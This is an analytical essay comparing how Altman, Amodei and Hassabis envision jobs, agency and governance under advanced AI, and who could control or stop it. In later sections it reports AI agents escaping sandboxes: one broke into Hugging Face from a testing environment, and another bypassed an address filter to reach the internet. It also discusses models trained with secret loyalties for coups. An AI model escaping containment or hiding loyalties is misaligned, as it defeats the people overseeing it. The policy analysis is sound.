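Altman imagined that people would still have jobs. He wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have "fake jobs" and are just playing games to entertain themselves. He hoped that the jobs of a thousand years from now would look just as fake to us, and had no doubt that they would feel important to the people doing them. His comparison is a good reason not to judge future lives by present standards.

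But however fake those jobs look to the farmer, somebody wants the work enough to pay for it, and people find it satisfying partly for that reason. The comparison shows that people can find meaning in strange work, but not that anyone will need to hire them.

Amodei found the economic question harder than the question of meaning. Hassabis said at Davos that the economics might, "strangely", be easier to solve than what happens to the human condition, and that questions of meaning and purpose kept him up at night. He was still optimistic, and mentioned extreme sports, art and exploring the stars. There is little direct evidence either way. Many people enjoy retirement, but their position differs from that of a 20-year-old who has never had a job and doesn't expect one. Retirees have worked for decades, they usually have savings, and society regards them as having earned their retirement.

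In 2026 Amodei still thought people could find purpose in stories and projects they loved, as long as they stopped tying their self-worth to the economic value they produced. He added that society might handle the change badly.

### Living on what AI produces

If people no longer earn money, somebody or something has to decide what they get. In 2024, Amodei speculated about a capitalist economy of AI systems that would give people huge amounts of resources. The AI systems would distribute these through a "secondary economy", based on what they thought made sense to reward in people, a judgement ultimately derived from human values. He also mentioned Whuffie, a reputation-based currency from a science fiction novel.

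He listed this possibility without recommending it, but it is worth examining because it is the only part of his essay in which AI systems decide what people deserve. Suppose they reward people for looking after elderly neighbours. More elderly people would get visitors, but some of the visitors would come for the reward, and everyone would have a reason to behave as the AI systems liked. A person who preferred to spend ten years writing an unfashionable novel would be rewarded only if the AI systems approved.

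Wages also favour some kinds of behaviour, often unfairly, but a worker who falls out with one employer can look for another with different tastes. In Amodei's secondary economy there might be no other employer, unless different AI systems rewarded different behaviour. An equal payment to everyone would avoid this problem, since nobody would have to please anyone to receive it, but it would also give people no reward for doing more for their neighbours.

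Living on payments isn't degrading in itself, since children, pensioners and people who inherit money all do it. It is less clear whether payments could replace the bargaining power that people get from their work.

### Does AI give people more agency?

Altman claimed that AGI would let individuals have more impact than ever before. But the AGI he describes would do much more to help people make choices about their own lives than choices about their society.

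If a company wanted to build a data centre in a town, AI could help every resident study the plans and write an excellent objection, and it could help the company answer them all by the next morning. But only the town's councillors would vote on the plans, however good a resident's AI was. AI could therefore give people more power to carry out their own projects without giving them more say in the rules everyone lives under, including rules about AI itself, such as what it will refuse to do.

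If everyone has the same help from AI, it gives nobody an advantage over anyone else. If a hundred people apply for one job and AI improves all their applications, 99 of them will still be disappointed. The same goes for elections, lawsuits and houses by the sea. Altman suggests that within a decade everyone on Earth may be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today. That could come true for everyone at once if it means designing a drug or making a film, but not if it means changing the direction of a country, because eight billion people can't all lead.

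Competition can also make it harder to turn down AI. If 99 of 100 applicants use AI to write their letters, the last is still free to write her own, but doing so puts her at a disadvantage. Altman expected many people to choose to live much as they did before. Amodei worried that people who turned down AI might fall further behind and form an underclass, though he thought it would be wrong to force anyone to accept it.

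The best defence of the leaders' optimism is that cures, wealth and free time are themselves freedoms. Amodei called people's control over their own bodies "biological freedom" and wrote that everyone should be able to choose what they want to become. A person with severe schizophrenia, or a mother who spends hours every day fetching water, has few real choices. A cure or a nearby tap would give them more control over their lives than voting does. Most people have little say in the rules anyway, since one vote among millions almost never decides an election. If the leaders' visions come true, billions of people could gain a great deal of this kind of freedom.

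I find this convincing but incomplete, because a freedom is worth less if someone else can take it away.

A patient who relies on a drug that only one company's AI can produce is healthier than before but also more dependent on that company.

Helpful AI could also reduce people's agency without anyone intending it. In January 2026 Amodei worried that people might end up "puppeted" by AI systems that watched their every move and told them exactly what to do and say. Their lives might go well by most measures, but they would lack freedom and pride in what they had done.

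The puppeteer is uncomfortably close to the "AI coach" that Amodei found very promising in 2024. The coach would study a person's interactions, help her learn to be more effective and always help her to be the best version of herself. Hassabis wants to build a universal assistant that goes everywhere with its user, and compared it to his human assistants, who he said know him better than he knows himself. Nobody would have to be forced to use such a system. A man might ask it how to answer a difficult email, then what to say to his daughter, then whether to take a job, and get better results each time than he would have alone. Following the advice would be sensible each time, but after a few years he might have stopped deciding anything for himself.

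Thinking of AI as a lever, as Altman did, wouldn't reveal the problem, because the man would be getting more done than ever. A better test would be to switch the assistant off for a month and see whether he had become more capable on his own, as with a good coach, or less capable, as with a puppeteer. Amodei proposed training AI to care about users' long-term interests in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. But an assistant that teaches people to manage without it may be less pleasant to use, and less profitable, than one they consult about everything.

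## Who would control the AI, by the leaders' own account?

People who depend on AI for medicine, income or advice also depend on whoever controls it. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have all made proposals about who should control it. We can compare these proposals by asking who would set the AI's goals, who could stop it, who could remove the people in charge, what would protect people without access, and what would happen if a proposed step failed or came too late.

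In late 2026 the companies still did much of their own policing. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The leaders' own proposals mostly go further than the accord.

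### Altman's two steps

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman suggested that the best path "might be something like" first solving alignment, so that AI reliably acts on what "we collectively really want" over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company ...". Users would have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on". He wanted the world to start discussing those bounds, and what collective alignment means, as soon as possible.

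Altman argued for spreading AI widely because society is resilient and adapts quickly. If millions of people use superintelligence in different ways, some will make bad mistakes, but others can notice and do something else. A single controller who made a bad mistake might have nobody to correct it.

Altman gave no procedure for finding out what people "collectively" want. Suppose an AI must give priority to one of three projects: curing disease, making energy cheap or raising incomes in poor countries. A third of people rank the projects in that order. Another third prefer energy, then incomes, then disease, and the rest prefer incomes, then disease, then energy. Two thirds of people then prefer disease to energy, two thirds prefer energy to incomes, and two thirds prefer incomes to disease. Whichever project the AI chooses, two thirds of people would have preferred one particular alternative.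 If people vote between two projects and then between the winner and the remaining project, the remaining project always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century. Democracies can live with it because their constitutions specify who votes, on what and in which order. Altman didn't even say who "we" are. He could have meant OpenAI's users, Americans or everyone alive.

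The word "really" makes this harder, since it means that AI should sometimes go against what people appear to want. Most people would agree that someone who scrolls through social media until two in the morning would rather have slept. They would agree much less about whether a student who wants to drop out of university to join a strict religious order really wants that, so somebody has to decide.

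If superintelligence becomes widely available only after somebody has solved alignment, then for a while only one party will have it, presumably the company that built it or a government that has taken it over. That company or government would decide when alignment counted as solved, who got access first and what the AI worked on in the meantime.

Even a short gap could matter a great deal. Altman wrote that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month. A company that kept its superintelligence to itself for six months would do five years' worth of research at the slower speed, or 60 years' worth at the faster one, before anyone else could start. It might have good reasons to delay releasing it, such as to run more safety tests.

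Competition could shorten the gap. If several companies built superintelligence at about the same time, each would want to sell it first. The best evidence for Altman's plan is the rapid fall in AI prices so far, which suggests that superintelligence would soon be cheap.

But cheap AI can still leave power concentrated. If OpenAI ran a superintelligence on its own computers and rented it to everyone, OpenAI could still change the AI's goals or cut off a customer. If OpenAI let everyone download the model instead, it would give up that power, but nobody could enforce society's "broad bounds", because users could retrain the model to ignore them. Several competing providers under one regulator might be a reasonable compromise, but the regulator would need a government's backing, and Altman also didn't want power to be too concentrated in one country.

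### Is it fair to ask for more from a short essay?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticised the plan in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, soon after Altman published it. He called the two steps contradictory, asking how users could be free to do what they want with an AI that acts on what people collectively want. Altman's bounds are a partial answer, since laws also set collective limits and leave people free within them. But then almost everything depends on the bounds, and Altman called for a conversation about them without offering his own view. Mowshowitz complained that Altman "passes the buck" to society to work them out.

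Mowshowitz also asked why anyone would expect people with so much power to share it voluntarily, and how sharing it between countries fits with talk that America must win the AI race. He doubted that people would keep their influence even if the power were spread out.

Mowshowitz's most useful comment is perhaps the one about the social media feed, which Altman gave as an example of misaligned AI. Mowshowitz pointed out that the feed is aligned with the company that runs it. The company has technical control and uses it for its own benefit, so better engineering alone wouldn't help the users.

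Altman's defenders could reply that he was writing a short, optimistic essay for the general public, and that the head of a company shouldn't decide society's rules anyway. A detailed plan from him for governing superintelligence would probably have drawn even more criticism, and deserved it.

Mowshowitz supplied part of this defence himself. The journalist Matt Yglesias had wanted Altman to name the new policies he thought a richer world could consider. Mowshowitz imagined an honest Altman answering that the world isn't rich enough for them yet, and that anyone who proposes painful trade-offs before they are clearly necessary will be attacked for it. He thought this was a strong argument. The imaginary Altman added that people could have the discussion later, with help from a superintelligence.

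This is a good defence of leaving the bounds open, because people will know much more about superintelligence once they have used it. It doesn't defend leaving the gap open as well, because people can decide later only if whoever holds the superintelligence lets them. Mowshowitz warned that nothing would force a future elite to keep to a social contract. Altman could have explained how OpenAI would guarantee the public a say without choosing any policy for them.

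### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

It would then use the lead to build overwhelming military strength and to offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become more isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed,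 in which democracies would keep the upper hand.

Amodei also expected this to help people living under dictators. Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia, has written about how to break a regime's psychological hold on its citizens. Amodei imagined everyone having a superhuman AI version of Popović in their pocket, which no government could block.

Amodei called the strategy his "current guess" and said it would take "extraordinarily wise decisions". Critics think it would make an AI race more dangerous. Even if it worked, it would settle only which countries had the best AI, not who in those countries gave the AI its orders or how the coalition made decisions.

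Amodei gave more detail in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that coalition members should share chips freely, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. They would also have to reject the use of AI for repression and adopt safeguards against it, so the coalition would restrain its own members as well as its adversaries. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

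Amodei didn't explain who would judge whether a member had broken these rules. This would be especially awkward if the member was the United States. In the same essay, he wrote that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If he is right, a small ally that got its AI from American companies would hesitate to accuse the American government of breaking the rules.

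### Whom Amodei would restrain

By then Amodei had also considered who might use AI to seize power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei listed four kinds of actor in order of how much they worried him:

| Actor | Why he worries | What he would do |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese Communist Party | It is autocratic, already runs a high-tech surveillance state and is second only to the United States in AI | Sell it no chips, chip-making tools or datacenters |
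| Democracies with competitive AI | AI needs so few people to operate it that a government could get around the safeguards that protect its own citizens | Forbid mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and watch autonomous weapons closely |
| Other non-democratic countries with large datacenters | They could seize the datacenters and use the AI inside | Create an international taboo against the worst abuses |
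| AI companies | They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users | Scrutinise how they are governed, and have them publicly promise not to stockpile weapons or use their products for propaganda |

The democracies that Amodei wants to arm come second in the ranking. He compared them to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

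Amodei thought existing law was too weak to enforce this. For example, the US Constitution probably doesn't prohibit the government from recording every conversation people have in public. In the past, nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out how loyal each citizen was. He therefore supported new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

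His main fear about autonomous weapons is that they would put too few "fingers on the button". A government that wants to use force against its own people currently needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that check could disappear without anyone repealing a law. Suppose the government needs 200 people, and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is less than 2 percent. If a drone army needs only five people, the chance that all five obey is about 90 percent. The example is simplified, because in reality people influence one another and one refusal often isn't enough to stop a crime.

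In June, Amodei proposed replacing this check with new ones. Courts or a legal review panel could have an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, developers could train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight, and the law would ban their domestic use. He also wanted anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. If a tax office used AI to examine a café owner's accounts, for example, she would have the right to AI at least as good for her defence. This is the leaders' most concrete proposal for protecting ordinary people, but if one company made both AIs, it would not help her in a dispute with that company.

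### Stopping a model before its release

Amodei wanted AI companies to be regulated much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aviation, where it decides whether aircraft are safe enough to fly. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism, since a government could use this power to punish a company it disliked.

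A rule about releases doesn't cover what a company does with a model before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face got out of a testing environment, so a ban on selling them wouldn't have prevented the break-in. Altman's plan has the same problem, because a company could use a superintelligence for months without offering it to anyone.

Amodei moved closer to solving this in the autumn, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They would check both the finished models and how Anthropic trains them, and report any incidents. This would make a secret much harder to keep, but being able to report a danger would not give the evaluators the power to stop it.

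Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then outlined a law that would add speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently" about whether AI could be built safely, "we would stop". By "we" he presumably meant Anthropic, so the company that profits from continuing would decide whether to stop.

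In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) objected that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a slowdown in the United States alone would probably not be enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. His plan includes what to do if the negotiations fail, which Amodei's outline mostly lacks.

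Of the three leaders, Amodei is clearest about who sets an AI's goals today. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of values and principles for Claude and trains Claude to follow it. Most of it explains the kind of character Claude should have, but a few rules are absolute, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons. Amodei hoped that by the end of 2026 Claude would almost never go against the spirit of the constitution. If Anthropic succeeds, the people who write the constitution will have enormous influence. In September he wrote that "society must have a say" in how AI is used, which would give society less control than a say in the AI's values.

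### Hassabis's standards body

In 2025 Hassabis told Perrigo that the world needed international standards for how companies build AI systems, "what designs and goals we give them", and how people use them. He wanted countries, companies and researchers to cooperate because AI built in one country can affect people everywhere. He also wanted to keep the technology away from "bad actors", from individuals to rogue nations, while letting scientists use it to cure diseases. He admitted that this was a hard problem.

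That year he also suggested three international institutions. The first would be a joint research centre for AGI, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory. The second would look for unsafe projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The third, something like a United Nations for AI, would sit above the other two, and many countries would help decide through it how to use AI. This proposal is the closest any of the three men came to saying who "we" are. It leaves open how the countries would vote and whether they could overrule the United States or China.

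In July 2026 Hassabis published a smaller and more practical plan. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he proposed a US-led AI standards body, which would vet the most advanced models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it and a government agency supervises it. The AI industry would likewise fund Hassabis's version. Technical experts would run it and the US government would oversee it, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).

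The arrangement has two advantages. The government struggles to hire people who understand frontier models, and an industry-funded body could pay them properly. One country could also set it up without waiting for a treaty. But a body funded by the handful of companies that train frontier models might find it much harder than FINRA does to tell one of them to stop. FINRA supervises about 3,000 firms, so it doesn't depend heavily on any one of them.

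The plan also offers less to the rest of the world. An American body could delay Google's next model but not a Chinese one, and people in other countries would have no say in decisions that affect them. Hassabis may see the plan as a first step towards the international institutions he described earlier, since one working regulator would give other countries something to copy or join.

Hassabis said much less about what would protect ordinary people. When Perrigo suggested that AGI might be bad for democracy, Hassabis answered that democracy had problems too and that people might have to "evolve to something else that's better". He thought they would need a new political philosophy. At Davos in January 2026, he said that what happens next is "for us to write, as humanity", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Like Altman when he spoke of "we", Hassabis did not explain how humanity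 would decide.

### The five questions

In the table below, "answered" means the leader said who would act and how. "Partly answered" means he said only who or only how, or covered only some cases. The answers describe what each man proposed, whether or not anyone has put it into practice.

| Question | Altman | Amodei | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the AI's goals? | Partly answered: "we" do, collectively, by no stated procedure | Partly answered: Anthropic writes Claude's constitution, and society should have a say in how AI is used | Partly answered: international standards would cover goals, but he didn't say how countries would agree on them |
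| Who can stop it? | Not addressed | Answered: the government could block a release, and courts or a legal panel could switch off autonomous weapons | Answered: a US-led body would vet models and could slow the industry |
| Who can remove those in charge? | Not addressed | Partly answered: Anthropic has an independent trust to hold it to its mission, and he wants stronger checks across the industry | Not addressed |
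| What protects people without access? | Partly answered: AI would be so cheap that few people would lack it | Partly answered: citizens of democracies would have new legal rights, and countries that joined the coalition would share the benefits | Not addressed: he called for a new political philosophy |
| What if a step fails or comes too late? | Partly answered: society would learn from its mistakes, but he gave no plan for a failure of alignment | Partly answered: Anthropic would stop if it thought AI couldn't be built safely, but its rivals might not | Partly answered: the standards body could slow American companies, but not foreign ones |

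Amodei does best in the table partly because he wrote the most. Axios put *The Adolescence of Technology* alone at 38 pages, while *The Gentle Singularity* takes a few minutes to read. Amodei's and Hassabis's proposals also became much more specific between 2024 and 2026, as the dangers became easier to see. Altman may have views on who should be able to stop an AI that the table doesn't show, but he had the same opportunity to write them down and chose to describe the 2030s instead.

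The answers are weakest on the question of removing those in charge, and several of the other questions depend on it. An off switch protects people only if whoever holds it is willing to use it, or can be replaced if they aren't. Amodei and Hassabis both give the US government a large role, so American voters would have some indirect control, as long as elections still worked and the government could still overrule the companies. A nurse in Nairobi whose clinic relied on an American AI would have no vote in those elections or on who ran the company.

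## Could one company or government end up with the power?

Voters can replace a government only if the people who carry out its orders accept the result. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but special forces officers refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If the hardliners had commanded obedient machines instead, nobody would have refused. Better alignment wouldn't have helped, because the machines would have done what their commanders wanted.

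### Power without accomplices

Amodei made this argument about autonomous weapons. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, applies it to everyone a ruler depends on, including officials, police, analysts and engineers. The report describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group take power.

A leader could replace people with AI that is loyal to him personally. Today, a president who gives an unlawful order has to persuade or frighten many people into following it. AI systems that answer only to the president would carry it out without persuasion or threats.

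Someone involved in training a model could also give it a secret loyalty. The model would work normally for its customers, perhaps including the army, until the person it secretly served needed it. Tests might not reveal the loyalty, and if the model did most of the work of building its successor, it could pass the loyalty on.

The third danger is exclusive access. If only a few people can use an AI that is far better than any other at strategy or hacking, nobody else can match them or defend against them. The head of a frontier lab would have this exclusive access between the time the lab finished such a model and the time it released it. Altman's plan for superintelligence does not address that period.

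Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards against each danger. Developers and governments should agree on rules about which uses of AI are legitimate, and developers should train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developers' own executives. Independent auditors should look for secret loyalties, and strict security should stop insiders from tampering with a model. To prevent exclusive access, labs should tell outsiders what their models can do and share the most powerful abilities with several institutions, so that a legislature or court has them as well as the executive branch.

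The first safeguard lets the AI refuse orders, as soldiers can. Somebody has to decide which orders it should refuse, and in a constitutional crisis both sides may claim to be the lawful government. Soldiers face the same difficulty, but each soldier decides separately. Ten thousand copies of one model are likely to reach the same conclusion, so all of them would refuse or none would. This would be an excellent protection if the model's judgement was sound, but it would fail completely if somebody had corrupted the model.

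AI could not replace an army or a civil service in December 2026, and a coup that relied on it would also be dangerous for the plotters. They would have to trust the AI with nearly everything, with few people left to check its work, and if it had goals of its own, they would lose power too. That risk might deter a cautious general, but it is less likely to deter someone who expects a rival to use AI to stage a coup first.

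### What a three-month lead is worth

Several companies and two countries can train very capable models, which is some protection against any one of them having exclusive access. Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Recursive self-improvement could make a lead of that length much more valuable.

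If one company follows the same path as another but three months later, the leader stays three months ahead however fast they go. But the faster they go, the more progress the leader makes in those three months. At the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues calculated for Anthropic, a three-month lead equals about five months of progress at the old speed. If AI made research 12 times as fast, the same lead would equal three years of progress, the gap that Amodei compared to marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

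The lead could also grow, since the company in front might attract more investment and buy more chips. But rivals can catch up by copying. Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and a company can train its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Thieves could erase a lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough chips can use to run the model.

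Labs therefore have good reasons to improve their security, above all to keep their models away from criminals and hostile governments. But a lab whose model nobody can steal or copy is also closer to exclusive access. Davidson and his co-authors want both strong security and shared access, which means someone other than the lab has to decide who gets access.

### Can anyone win the race?

Amodei proposed an entente strategy, in which democracies would get powerful AI before a hostile country could. In October 2024 the physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The Hopium Wars* that the strategy was fundamentally flawed and against the national security interests of the United States, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Unlike an arms race, he argued, a race to build something that nobody knows how to control can't have a winner, because the first country to finish would be the first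 to lose control.

Tegmark instead proposed developing "tool AI", which does particular jobs under binding safety standards, and not building AGI until someone could show how to control it. He expected China to restrain its own companies out of self-interest, because the Communist Party does not want to hand power to a machine either.

The objection depends on how likely the winner is to keep control of the AI. If the winner were nearly certain to keep it, Tegmark's argument would fail and the main worry would be what the winner did next. Tegmark worries about an AI that doesn't obey, while the coup researchers worry about one that does. A race makes both outcomes more likely because it leaves less time for safety work and rewards secrecy.

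In his fullest reply, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology almost as quickly, and if every company in the democracies held back, the autocracies would carry on. He saw no way to persuade the autocracies to stop, and no way to enforce a promise if they made one. He preferred to deny them chips. That might give the democracies a few years' lead, which they could use to build AI more carefully.

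RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on this reasoning in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. If the careful company drops out, the chance falls to 60 percent, so it should stay in the race even though it thinks the race is very dangerous.

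But both figures are for a world in which companies are racing. If everyone agreed to slow down and that raised the odds to 95 percent, the agreement would be better than either outcome. The calculation is a good reason for a company not to stop alone, but not an argument against trying to get everyone to stop. Any company that considers itself more careful than the others can also use the same reasoning. If every lab does, they will all keep racing, though most of them will be wrong about being more careful.

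In July 2026, employees of the labs made a related point in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The employees treated the lack of enforcement, which Amodei had taken as given, as a problem people could work on.

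By September Amodei had partly changed his mind. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

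He still defended his opposition to earlier calls for a pause. He argued that nobody in 2023 would have known what to do with the extra time, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries people. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

This brought him closer to his critics on speed, but in November he still rejected a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticized his wider strategy. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to run both races. He also considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

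The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei's September plan amounted to slowing down to 50, when the only safe thing to do was stop. After the November essay, he revised the speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

### Who can overrule the head of a lab?

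Until governments agree on limits, the companies make most of these decisions. Each of the three has a different way to overrule its chief executive.

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI from the start, and in November 2023 its board used that legal power to dismiss Altman. But the board couldn't keep the company together without him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

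In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, while Microsoft held about 27 percent. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to be satisfied before the change went ahead, secured a commitment that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions.

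The Foundation still has the formal power to replace Altman, but almost the same people sat on both boards after the change, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves. A long halt to OpenAI's work could also cost the Foundation billions of dollars that it intends to spend on charity.

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees own no shares in the company. Anthropic designed the Trust to elect a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority, who could then dismiss Amodei. The trustees don't profit from using this power badly, but they choose their own successors, and nobody outside Anthropic elected them.

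The Trust's independence is also limited, because under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Critics complained that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how large, which makes it hard to tell how much the trustees could do against the wishes of Amazon, Google and the other big investors. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, so its directors now also have to deal with the stock market.

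Hassabis has the least formal independence of the three. Google owns DeepMind, and he reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years trying to negotiate a legal structure with more autonomy, and that Google had turned it down. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold special shares that give them slightly more than half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Google ended the pledge against military uses, which is an example of how little a promise made to Hassabis could bind his employer. Outsiders learned of that change because Google had published both the old principles and the new ones. They would have found it harder to detect a change to a private commitment.

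### The dispute with the Pentagon

A government can put pressure on a lab no matter how the lab's board works. In 2025 Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million to supply the US Department of Defense with AI. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

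In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline and threatened to penalize Anthropic if it refused. He said he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or use a Cold War law to compel it to cooperate. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. He refused, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would declare the company a supply chain risk.

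Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation. Amodei decided to refuse, though his board could have overruled him, and the government could punish him for it, subject to the courts. The public could read the threats and the legal arguments but could not check how the armed forces had been using Claude on classified networks, which was the subject of the two exceptions.

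The Pentagon had a serious argument that a company able to veto a lawful military operation is itself an example of private power over the state, because Amodei, unlike an elected government, doesn't answer to voters. Anthropic could reply that any supplier may decline to sell something, and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, as Amodei had already warned.

Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the government from getting AI. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Altman said that this agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, but the government still had a supplier that had accepted its terms. Competition between labs makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also makes it easier for a government to find a willing supplier. A coup that needs hundreds of officers can fail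 because a few of them refuse, whereas all the AI companies would have to refuse to stop a government that needs only one supplier. If four companies could do the job and each independently had an even chance of refusing, all four would refuse only one time in 16.

### OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay

In 2026 the labs also had to decide whether to stop their own work. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting that policy at the time and that the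 new monitoring added about 20 percent to the compute OpenAI needed. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that extra compute to build a better model.

OpenAI paused more of its work the next month. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a machine can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was fixed and attacked its own system to look for other weaknesses. The pause ended on 1 October.

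Three days after the escape, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). There was no such standard to apply to his own company that week. OpenAI decided to pause, set the conditions for restarting and judged when it had met them. Its board or the Foundation could have stepped in, but outsiders had to rely largely on OpenAI's account of what had happened.

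OpenAI was at least unusually frank in that account, admitting that its safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough) had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning, though it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November it had a system that could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's staff still decide when to give the order.

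On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making its models more capable to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

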